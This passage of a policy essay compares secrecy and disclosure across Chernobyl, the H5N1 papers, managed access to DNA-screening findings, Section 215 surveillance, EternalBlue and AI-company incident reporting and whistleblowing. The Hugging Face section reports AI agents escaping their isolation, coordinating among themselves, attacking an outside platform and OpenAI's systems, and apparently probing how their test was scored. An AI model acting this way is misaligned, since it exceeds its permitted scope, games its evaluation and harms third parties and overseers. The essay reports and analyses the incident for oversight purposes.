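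A warning might not have stopped the test either. The Leningrad crew had knowingly broken the rules to restore electricity production. The Chernobyl crew could not reach the planned power of at least 700 megawatts and went ahead at 200. But they would have been taking a different kind of risk if they had known that the shutdown button could itself cause an accident.

The reactor's design was a more important cause of the accident than secrecy, though secrecy helped the bad design survive. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was also responsible for the reactor's design. Steinberg thought the ministry's immunity from outside criticism had made it arrogant. The IAEA concluded that independent reviewers would surely have found the faults.

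### What the Soviet Union told the world

The clearest deliberate concealment came after the accident. On 3 July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government's commission of inquiry, told the Politburo that operators' mistakes were the main cause but that the reactor also had serious flaws, including the design of its rods. He concluded that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" (Savranskaya, *Top Secret Chernobyl*, 2020). In August a Soviet delegation told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken many rules, but did not mention the rod fault. The IAEA's first report largely accepted this account.

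According to Steinberg, the Kurchatov Institute had already considered 13 explanations that May and June and kept only one, in which the descending rods and the steam together caused the surge. The institute then prepared the report for Vienna.

The concealment did not last. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the power surge from steam alone, so they looked for another cause. The Soviet delegation had given them data on the position of the rods, and by the end of the year the analysis was pointing to the rod fault. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987. The institutes still refused to give Steinberg the reactor's recorded data for his own investigation, but he found it at the Supreme Court, among the evidence from the criminal case.

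This secrecy came after the accident, when engineers were already modifying the other RBMKs, so it mainly hurt the operators. The delegation had accused them of breaking some rules that did not exist. INSAG-7 withdrew several of those accusations but still criticised the crew for changing the test on the spot.

### Who hears about AI failures

Chernobyl supports the fairly narrow rule that people who run a system need to know how it has failed, under what conditions, and the reasons for the limits in their instructions. They can be told this without publishing it. The ministry could have briefed every RBMK control room about the Leningrad accident and still kept the files from foreigners. For AI, the people who need such facts include the developer's own staff, businesses that run its models, and other developers whose models may have the same fault.

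New laws require some reporting, mostly to governments. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, the most capable of their time. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of reportable incidents.

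New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A short deadline helps if other people are still exposed to the same fault, though after three days a developer may know little about the cause.

California keeps the reports largely confidential. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries. According to CalMatters, the public cannot get either kind of report through a public records request. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the office instead gives the governor and legislature an annual, anonymised summary that combines incidents.

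This confidentiality hides weaknesses from attackers and may make companies more candid, because their rivals cannot read what they write. But an annual summary without names may be too late and too vague for a business that has to decide whether to keep running a model. The business may never learn why a similar model failed elsewhere if the explanation is in a confidential incident report or a government's unpublished test results.

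### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI disclosed much more about an incident in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. It invited two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published about six weeks after the break-in. It found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Others who run many agents can use the finding about communication to check whether their own agents are isolated.

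The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Borets, by contrast, could not read one shift log. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice and gave them broader data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

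OpenAI kept considerable control over the investigation. It set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers could say whether it had removed anything important, and they wrote that, except where noted, it had not. They did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They also admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

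The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had already urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work. A reader commenting on the *Brief independent investigation* went further and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and for a law requiring investigations of serious enough incidents.

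## Bird flu papers and restricted access to biological findings

In 2011, a US advisory board recommended selective sharing for two papers on bird flu, an arrangement that Chernobyl's operators never benefited from. The plan collapsed because nobody could work out who would do the sharing.

The H5N1 strain of influenza had been killing large numbers of birds since 1997. It rarely infected people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. They had caught it from poultry, and scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread between people. In 2006 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, recommended research on this question. NIH then funded Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced an altered virus that could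 spread through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers usually use to study how flu might affect people.

### The advice to redact

Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The editors asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that NIH manages. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes five and a half weeks of emails and conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials.

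The board had never asked for a restriction before. In 2005 it had supported full publication of two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, a decision that its acting chair, Paul Keim, later partly regretted. This time, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the vote for redaction was unanimous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had worried that redacting papers was a slippery slope, but decided the experiments were too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, another member, supported the research but pointed out that nobody could take the findings back once they were in print.

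Fouchier had already told a conference that the virus could become airborne in mammals. In Bostrom's terms, the idea was public, and the board was trying to withhold only the data.

Many flu researchers thought even this was a mistake. Health officials in countries with outbreaks might use the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose which vaccines to prepare. The government's position was also awkward. "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it," said David Fidler, who teaches international law at Indiana University.

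### Nobody to hand out the full papers

The advice depended on someone deciding who could read the full papers. One of the laboratories was Dutch, and the journals had readers around the world. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that "an authority able and willing to decide on distribution did not exist". Reagan's 1985 directive also made this harder, since it had tried to rule out any category between unrestricted and classified research.

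The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Selective release might also wreck an agreement for countries to share flu samples and information, which the World Health Organization (WHO) had spent years negotiating. Officials in Indonesia, where the virus had ruined poultry farmers, were likely to see redaction as rich countries keeping useful findings to themselves.

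So the board could recommend full publication or none. A WHO meeting in February, attended mostly by flu researchers, had favoured full publication. The researchers had also revised their papers and explained that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which some readers had not understood. The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, which used a less dangerous virus, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

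NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone do harm in the near term, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused directly and soon. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones and existing surveillance could not spot a fast-spreading strain in time. Both sides agreed on a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them.

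The 12–6 vote is therefore a poor measure of how many members preferred openness to restriction. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have chosen controlled access if it had been possible.

Some members also objected to how the board reached its decision. Osterholm complained that the presentations were one-sided, and David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had too little time to assess new data. NIH had paid for the research, ran the board and funded many of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of upsetting his funder. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

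### An export licence for a scientific paper

Kawaoka's paper came out in early May. Fouchier faced another obstacle because the Dutch government had decided that sending the details of his work outside the European Union was an export that needed a licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that many officials wanted to block the paper and had no other legal tool. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

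European rules exempt fundamental research, so Fouchier argued his work was fundamental, though at other times he had said it was meant to help prevent or treat bird flu. Erasmus went to court over the principle and lost in September 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to complain about. Like the *Progressive* case, the dispute ended without a higher court deciding whether the government had the power it had used.

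Export law was a poor fit for the problem. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, noted that a scientist could publish in a Dutch journal without a licence, even though readers abroad might have the article within minutes. It was also unclear whether giving a talk or sending an email required a licence. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed an independent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. The government rejected the idea in 2014, saying that its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

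### From controlling papers to controlling grants

In early 2012 about 40 flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment. Their moratorium ended in January 2013, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015). During the summer of 2014, American government laboratories accidentally shipped live anthrax and found forgotten samples of smallpox. That October the White House suspended new grants for gain-of-function research, meaning research that gives an organism new properties, on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. By then people worried at least as much about accidents as about terrorists using published research.

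These measures moved the decision from the finished paper to the experiment. That made sense, because a funder can refuse a grant before there are any findings to restrict. The board had received the flu papers only after the work was complete and one author had announced his results. It had recommended early review in 2007, but scientists resisted and the government did little. On the day the board reconvened in 2012, the government finally told agencies to identify and monitor risky projects they funded. Keim complained that the policy did not require review by people with no stake in the work.

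The rules have kept changing. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered that it be revised or replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for certain research abroad.

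Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* describes a shift from relying mainly on lists to a broader test of risk. A list can miss a new danger, but laboratories can easily check whether it covers their work. Under a risk test, researchers have to guess how an official will judge their work, and cautious ones may avoid harmless research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter rules fear the wording is too vague.

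### A working version of managed access

In 2025 *Science* published Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* under much the kind of arrangement the board had wanted in 2011. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. The researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences looked different but their shape, and perhaps their effect, stayed the same. The screening software could not reliably detect the new versions.

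The team tested 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. It worked only on computers, so it did not show that any redesigned protein would be harmful, but it did find a gap in the screening. A White House biosecurity official who saw an early draft in 2023 advised the researchers not to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025).

They treated the gap like a software flaw, telling the people who could fix it and keeping quiet in public. The main screening systems had a first fix within about two weeks. The team then tried more proteins and improved the fixes. In July 2024 it briefed an industry group that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. Deciding what to publish took far longer, between a year and a half and nearly two years, according to Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft.

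The researchers asked how much each piece of information would help an attacker who could already download the same AI tools. This let them publish considerably more in the final paper than in the draft they released in December 2024. They sorted the information they left out into three tiers, which co-author Tessa Alexanian described on a Microsoft Research podcast.

| Withheld material | How much it might help an attacker |
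|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | A little, by saving the work of generating them |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the screening caught | Quite a bit more |
| The complete software | Possibly a lot, because everything is ready to run |

Researchers who want the material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the nonprofit where Alexanian works. They state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The committee starts by assuming that most applicants should get access and looks for reasons to refuse. It tells rejected applicants why it turned them down, and they can reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms.

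According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. The project also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. Without lasting funding, restricted material may end up lost or unprotected.

So the scheme had an organisation willing to judge requests, rules for judging them, funding, and a journal that accepted the arrangement before publication, all of which the flu papers lacked. Its problem was also easier, because the DNA companies could update their software before the public learned of the gap, while nobody could immunise the world's population against a new flu. The companies already belonged to a group that shared security information, whereas the people who needed the flu data included health officials in many countries, some of whom distrusted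 the United States.

The scheme still has weaknesses. Rejected applicants must appeal to the organisation that rejected them, and release depends on someone deciding that the risk has fallen, whereas Obama's classification order requires a release date. The findings also age quickly. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies, said on the podcast that the AI tools in the study were already two years old and that he would like to see the study repeated every six months.

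Other researchers want to apply managed access much more widely. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes it for AI tools, and a proposal in *Science* would restrict the most worrying data about pathogens. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) objects that such rules might have covered much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus, including studies of how mutations helped it enter cells or evade antibodies. Waiting a few weeks for a committee could be disastrous in the first month of a pandemic, though it may not matter much to someone checking a screening program.

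### Why tests of AI are hard to publish

An uplift study is the most direct way to find out whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Researchers give one group an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do, often on harmless stand-in tasks. But if a study finds that a model helps a great deal, an attacker could learn from the published details which model to use and for what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that developers and researchers report results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they are sensitive.

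The public evidence is patchy. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may have been unrepresentative, and the models soon became outdated. A later study by Anthropic found that a model without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with harmless stand-in tasks, though such tasks may leave out the hardest step. Another model beat 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, but answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether such tests overstate or understate the danger.

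When a company says it added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help novices, outsiders who can't see the test have no good way to judge whether the company was too cautious or not cautious enough.

Many of the specialised tools are open to anyone. In one survey cited by Bengio and colleagues, only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another, 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and freely available. Withholding test results does not restrict those tools, though it may make them harder for an attacker to find or use well.

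### The complaint about unchecked secrets

Some biosecurity researchers think that their field has become too secretive to catch its own mistakes. Senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they often can't explain their judgement without revealing what worries them. Junior researchers then defer to them and concentrate on a few approved ideas. Outsiders have even less information. Suppose someone proposes spending $40 billion to stockpile powered respirators for 1 percent of the world's population (80 million respirators at $500 each). A government would reasonably want to know which threats justify the expense, and the advocate may feel unable to say.

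The usual reply resembles Judge Warren's argument in the *Progressive* case, that wrongly withholding something does less lasting damage than wrongly publishing it. This is a good reason to withhold the recipe for a dangerous virus, but a much weaker reason to avoid discussing which defences work or how much to spend on them. Some of the silence on those subjects has other causes, since writing things up takes time and organisations worry about their donors and reputations.

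The DNA screening study suggests that researchers can often publish more than they first think. According to Alexanian, many earlier warnings about AI and biology had little data, and scientists who had read them found this study more convincing because it included some. Researchers with access to the withheld material can also rerun the analysis and look for errors, although their nondisclosure agreements may limit how much of the evidence they can show others.

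## Surveillance leaks and stolen hacking tools

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had signed a nondisclosure agreement, like the researchers who receive the withheld DNA-screening data. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. People often cite his case to argue that a government that hides too much will eventually drive someone to leak its secrets.

### A secret reading of Section 215

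On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published the first article based on Snowden's documents. It revealed that the NSA was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

The fullest public account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The collection of calling records began in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government moved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records "relevant to an authorized investigation". The court accepted the government's argument that practically all calling records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered.

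The government's reading of Section 215 was strange. The law allowed the FBI to obtain records, but these went to the NSA. The companies also had to hand over new records every day, before anyone had connected those records to a particular investigation.

The court limited how the NSA used the records. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach slightly more than a million numbers (100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000).

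### How secrecy disabled the checks

The surveillance court heard only from the government, so nobody argued that the programme was unlawful. The court did not write an opinion explaining its legal reasoning until August 2013, seven years after it first approved the programme and almost three months after the leak. In 2009 the judges did find that the NSA's systems had never been properly designed to follow the court's rules, but they learned of such problems from the government. Former judges told the oversight board that hearing opposing views would have greatly helped them assess new programmes.

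Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 while the programme was running. Members of the intelligence and judiciary committees could read the court's original order. Other members could at most read a five-page briefing paper in a secure room, and they could not copy it or take their notes away. Officials wrote in the paper that the orders covered "substantially all" of the calls the companies handled, but did not explain how the law permitted this. Members could not consult their personal staff, who were not eligible for the necessary clearance. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not offer the paper to the rest of the House.

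On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper falsely said no, then added "not wittingly". Wyden had told Clapper's office a day earlier that he would ask the question, according to MPR News' *Senate critic says intelligence chief contradicted himself* (2013). Wyden could not contradict him publicly without revealing classified information, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* points out that the committee also let the answer stand. After the leak, Clapper apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer, according to CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data*.

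Ordinary courts could not help either. In early 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them. The telephone companies knew about the orders but could not tell their customers. After Snowden's disclosures, appeals judges wrote that new plaintiffs "need not speculate", in a passage quoted by emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015).

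Some failures had causes other than secrecy. The oversight board had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office only a week before the first article appeared.

None of this clearly broke classification rules, so the programme's secrecy counts as overclassification only under the broader definition, which takes public consent into account. The government commonly classifies documents about its own legal authority, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*. But the government could have published its reading of Section 215 without naming any suspect or telephone company.

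### What the programme was worth

The briefing paper described the programme as an essential tool against terrorism. After the leak, officials credited the NSA's surveillance programmes with 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which had involved Section 215 records. The oversight board, which had access to classified material, examined all 12 and sorted them by what the records had contributed, counting some cases more than once.

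| Contribution of the telephone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent US link | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped the FBI decide which urgent leads to follow first | 4 |
| Arguably helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped discover or disrupt a plot | 0 |

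The best-known example was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails. The telephone records later supplied an unknown number for one conspirator, but the FBI already knew who he was. The records arguably helped to find only one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to a terrorist group in Somalia. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In Moalin's appeal, *United States v. Moalin*, the judges reviewed the classified record and found that the telephone data had not been necessary to justify the wiretap on his phone. They added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, that impression was inconsistent with the record.

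The board concluded that the programme had never made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, and found no sign of deliberate abuse. It recommended ending the programme, but two of its five members disagreed. One of them, Rachel Brand, thought that the safeguards kept the actual intrusion on privacy small, and that a programme's legal basis need not be public to be legitimate. She noted that more than a dozen surveillance court judges had accepted the government's interpretation of the law. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they heard only the government's side, but one judge in an ordinary court who heard both sides also ruled for the government.

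The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), holding that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. If Congress had wanted to shrink Americans' privacy so much, the judges wrote, "we would expect such a momentous decision to be preceded by substantial debate". Weeks later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the telephone companies, and the programme ended that November. The Act also repaired some of the failed checks by letting the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers in new kinds of cases and requiring the government to review important opinions for release. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit also found the old programme unlawful but upheld the convictions of Moalin and three others (Setzer, 2020, *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules*).

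### Does overreach cause leaks?

Snowden later said that Clapper's answer to Wyden had been his breaking point. But a 2016 House Intelligence Committee review found that he had begun downloading documents in bulk about eight months before that answer, shortly after a dispute with managers. The review also found that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. The committee was hostile to Snowden, but its point about timing is sound. The dates show that Clapper's false answer did not cause the leak, but they do not disprove Snowden's motive, since he may have objected to surveillance for years.

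The Pentagon Papers fit the claim better. Daniel Ellsberg had worked on the secret history of the Vietnam War and tried to get senators to release it before he gave it to the *New York Times* in 1971. The history showed that several administrations had misled the public. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case for stopping publication, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. The government has broad powers to keep secrets, but newspapers can usually print the ones they get. McCraw and Gikow (2013), in *The End to an Unspoken Bargain*, recall that the *Times*'s lawyer, Alexander Bickel, called this relationship between government secrecy and the press a "disorderly situation".

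Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord. Police arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the next year. He wanted to impress his friends, according to *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a Bulwark essay by a former intelligence officer. His leak had nothing to do with overreach. Investigators had given him a Top Secret clearance despite his history of violent and racist remarks at school.

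A simpler explanation for leaks is that too many people hold secrets. Suppose each of the roughly 1.4 million Americans with Top Secret clearances in 2019 had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking something serious in a given year. On average, about 1.4 serious leaks would occur each year, and the chance of at least one would be 75 percent. The real probability is unknown and surely varies from person to person, but with so many people, even very careful screening leaves some risk.

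Overclassification is still partly to blame under this explanation. The Air Force needed technicians like Teixeira to run its many classified networks, and The Bulwark's essay argues that classifying less would reduce the number of people who need access. But the remedy is different, because telling the public more about surveillance law would not have stopped Teixeira, while giving fewer people access to the documents might have.

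Some leaks come from officials who benefit from secrecy. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, the Columbia law professor David Pozen (2013) argued that the government condemns leaks but tolerates many because senior officials find them useful. An official can use a leak to test a policy, send a message to a foreign government or shape the news without taking responsibility. If prosecutors punished every unauthorised leak, reporters would assume that any remaining leaks were propaganda. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks*, a summary of Pozen's argument, also describes leaks as a "safety valve". Pozen's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *The Leaky Leviathan*, counted fewer than a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in US history.

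The political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) replied that the government wants to stop more leaks but can't, because of legal and technological limits and political pressure. The small number of prosecutions fits both views. Pozen's account helps explain why leaks are common even when nobody has uncovered a scandal. Overclassification probably adds to the number of leaks, because an official who wants to discuss foreign policy with a reporter will find it hard to avoid classified subjects.

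Overreach is therefore a poor predictor of who will leak, but it strongly affects what happens after a leak. Snowden's disclosures led to a court ruling and a new law because they exposed a programme that judges and legislators were unwilling to defend once they could discuss it openly. Teixeira's leaks led mainly to tighter security.

### EternalBlue

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The public still doesn't know how the group got them. On 14 April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers shared files. An attacker could use it to take over a computer across a network without a password or any mistake by the user, so a program built on it could spread from machine to machine by itself.

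Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One compared using it to "fishing with dynamite" because it gathered so much intelligence. Some had worried about what would happen if it leaked, but the agency told Microsoft about the flaw it exploited only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

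On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June another attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and did far more financial damage. Both governments attributed it to Russia.

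Hospitals had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix before the attack, so the NSA was not solely to blame. But an organisation with thousands of computers may need longer, and some were using versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. If the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, many more machines would have been safe by 2017. The country would also have lost whatever intelligence the tool produced, and outsiders cannot judge how much that was worth. The people who bore the risk had no part in the decision to keep the flaw secret and did not know that anyone was making it.

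### How long to keep a flaw secret

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report software flaws. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying or police work. If the board decides on disclosure, the government tells the company that makes the product, normally within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year.

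The process includes departments that want computers to be secure, but it has weaknesses. Agreements with foreign partners or contractors can exempt a flaw from review. The NSA, which has an interest in keeping some flaws secret, runs the secretariat. The government disclosed 39 flaws to companies in the 2023 fiscal year but did not say how many it kept secret.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how quickly others find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in browsers and other software and estimated 15 to 20 percent a year. If those rates held steady, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within five years would be between about 25 percent (1 − 0.943⁵) and 67 percent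 (1 − 0.8⁵). The range is wide partly because the studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Neither estimate includes theft, which is how others got EternalBlue. AI models that search for flaws will probably make rediscovery faster.

Private researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company about a flaw privately and publish it after an agreed period or a fixed deadline. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90, plus another 30 for users to install a fix if the company produces one in time. When attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero allows only seven days for a fix.

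A deadline stops a company from ignoring a flaw indefinitely, though users may be exposed if the company misses the deadline. If nobody acts, a flaw under coordinated disclosure becomes public, while one withheld under the government's process stays secret until the board reverses its decision. A fixed deadline makes less sense when nobody knows how to repair the flaw, as may be true of some weaknesses in AI models.

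### What AI employees may say

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. The agreements also forbade employees from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

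These terms went well beyond protecting technical secrets, because a promise not to criticise the company also covers opinions about whether it is careful. Like the secret interpretation of Section 215, the agreements also kept outsiders from learning that the restriction existed, so they couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets, but asked companies not to punish those who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because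 those laws focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

California's SB 53 now meets part of that request. AI developers may not punish or silence employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. But these protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may not qualify. They also cover only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, not to newspapers.

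Some employees have gone public anyway. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described departures from Anthropic and OpenAI in February. Fortune (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. The same article quoted a claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Mills (2026) gives the broadest account so far in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that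 executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

Two dozen sources are hard to dismiss as a few unhappy employees, but people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. Readers also can't see the test results that alarmed the sources. The companies could settle some of this uncertainty by letting outside investigators read the results, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

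Mills also found that people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. That would keep the models away from criminals, but as Anthropic's spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would also stop customers and most outside researchers from testing the models, so employees would be among the few people who could warn anyone about them.

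## Voluntary secrecy among AI researchers

AI researchers began to withhold results, though no law required it, years before any company had a model that its own staff considered too dangerous to release. Like Leo Szilard in 1939, they feared that publishing would help someone build something dangerous, and they had to decide for themselves what to withhold and from whom.

### MIRI's closed research

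The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, works on the risk that AI more capable than people will escape human control. In 2017 it began looking for a new way to build AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Nearly all modern AI is built with gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts a model's numbers little by little until the model performs well. The resulting models are hard to interpret.

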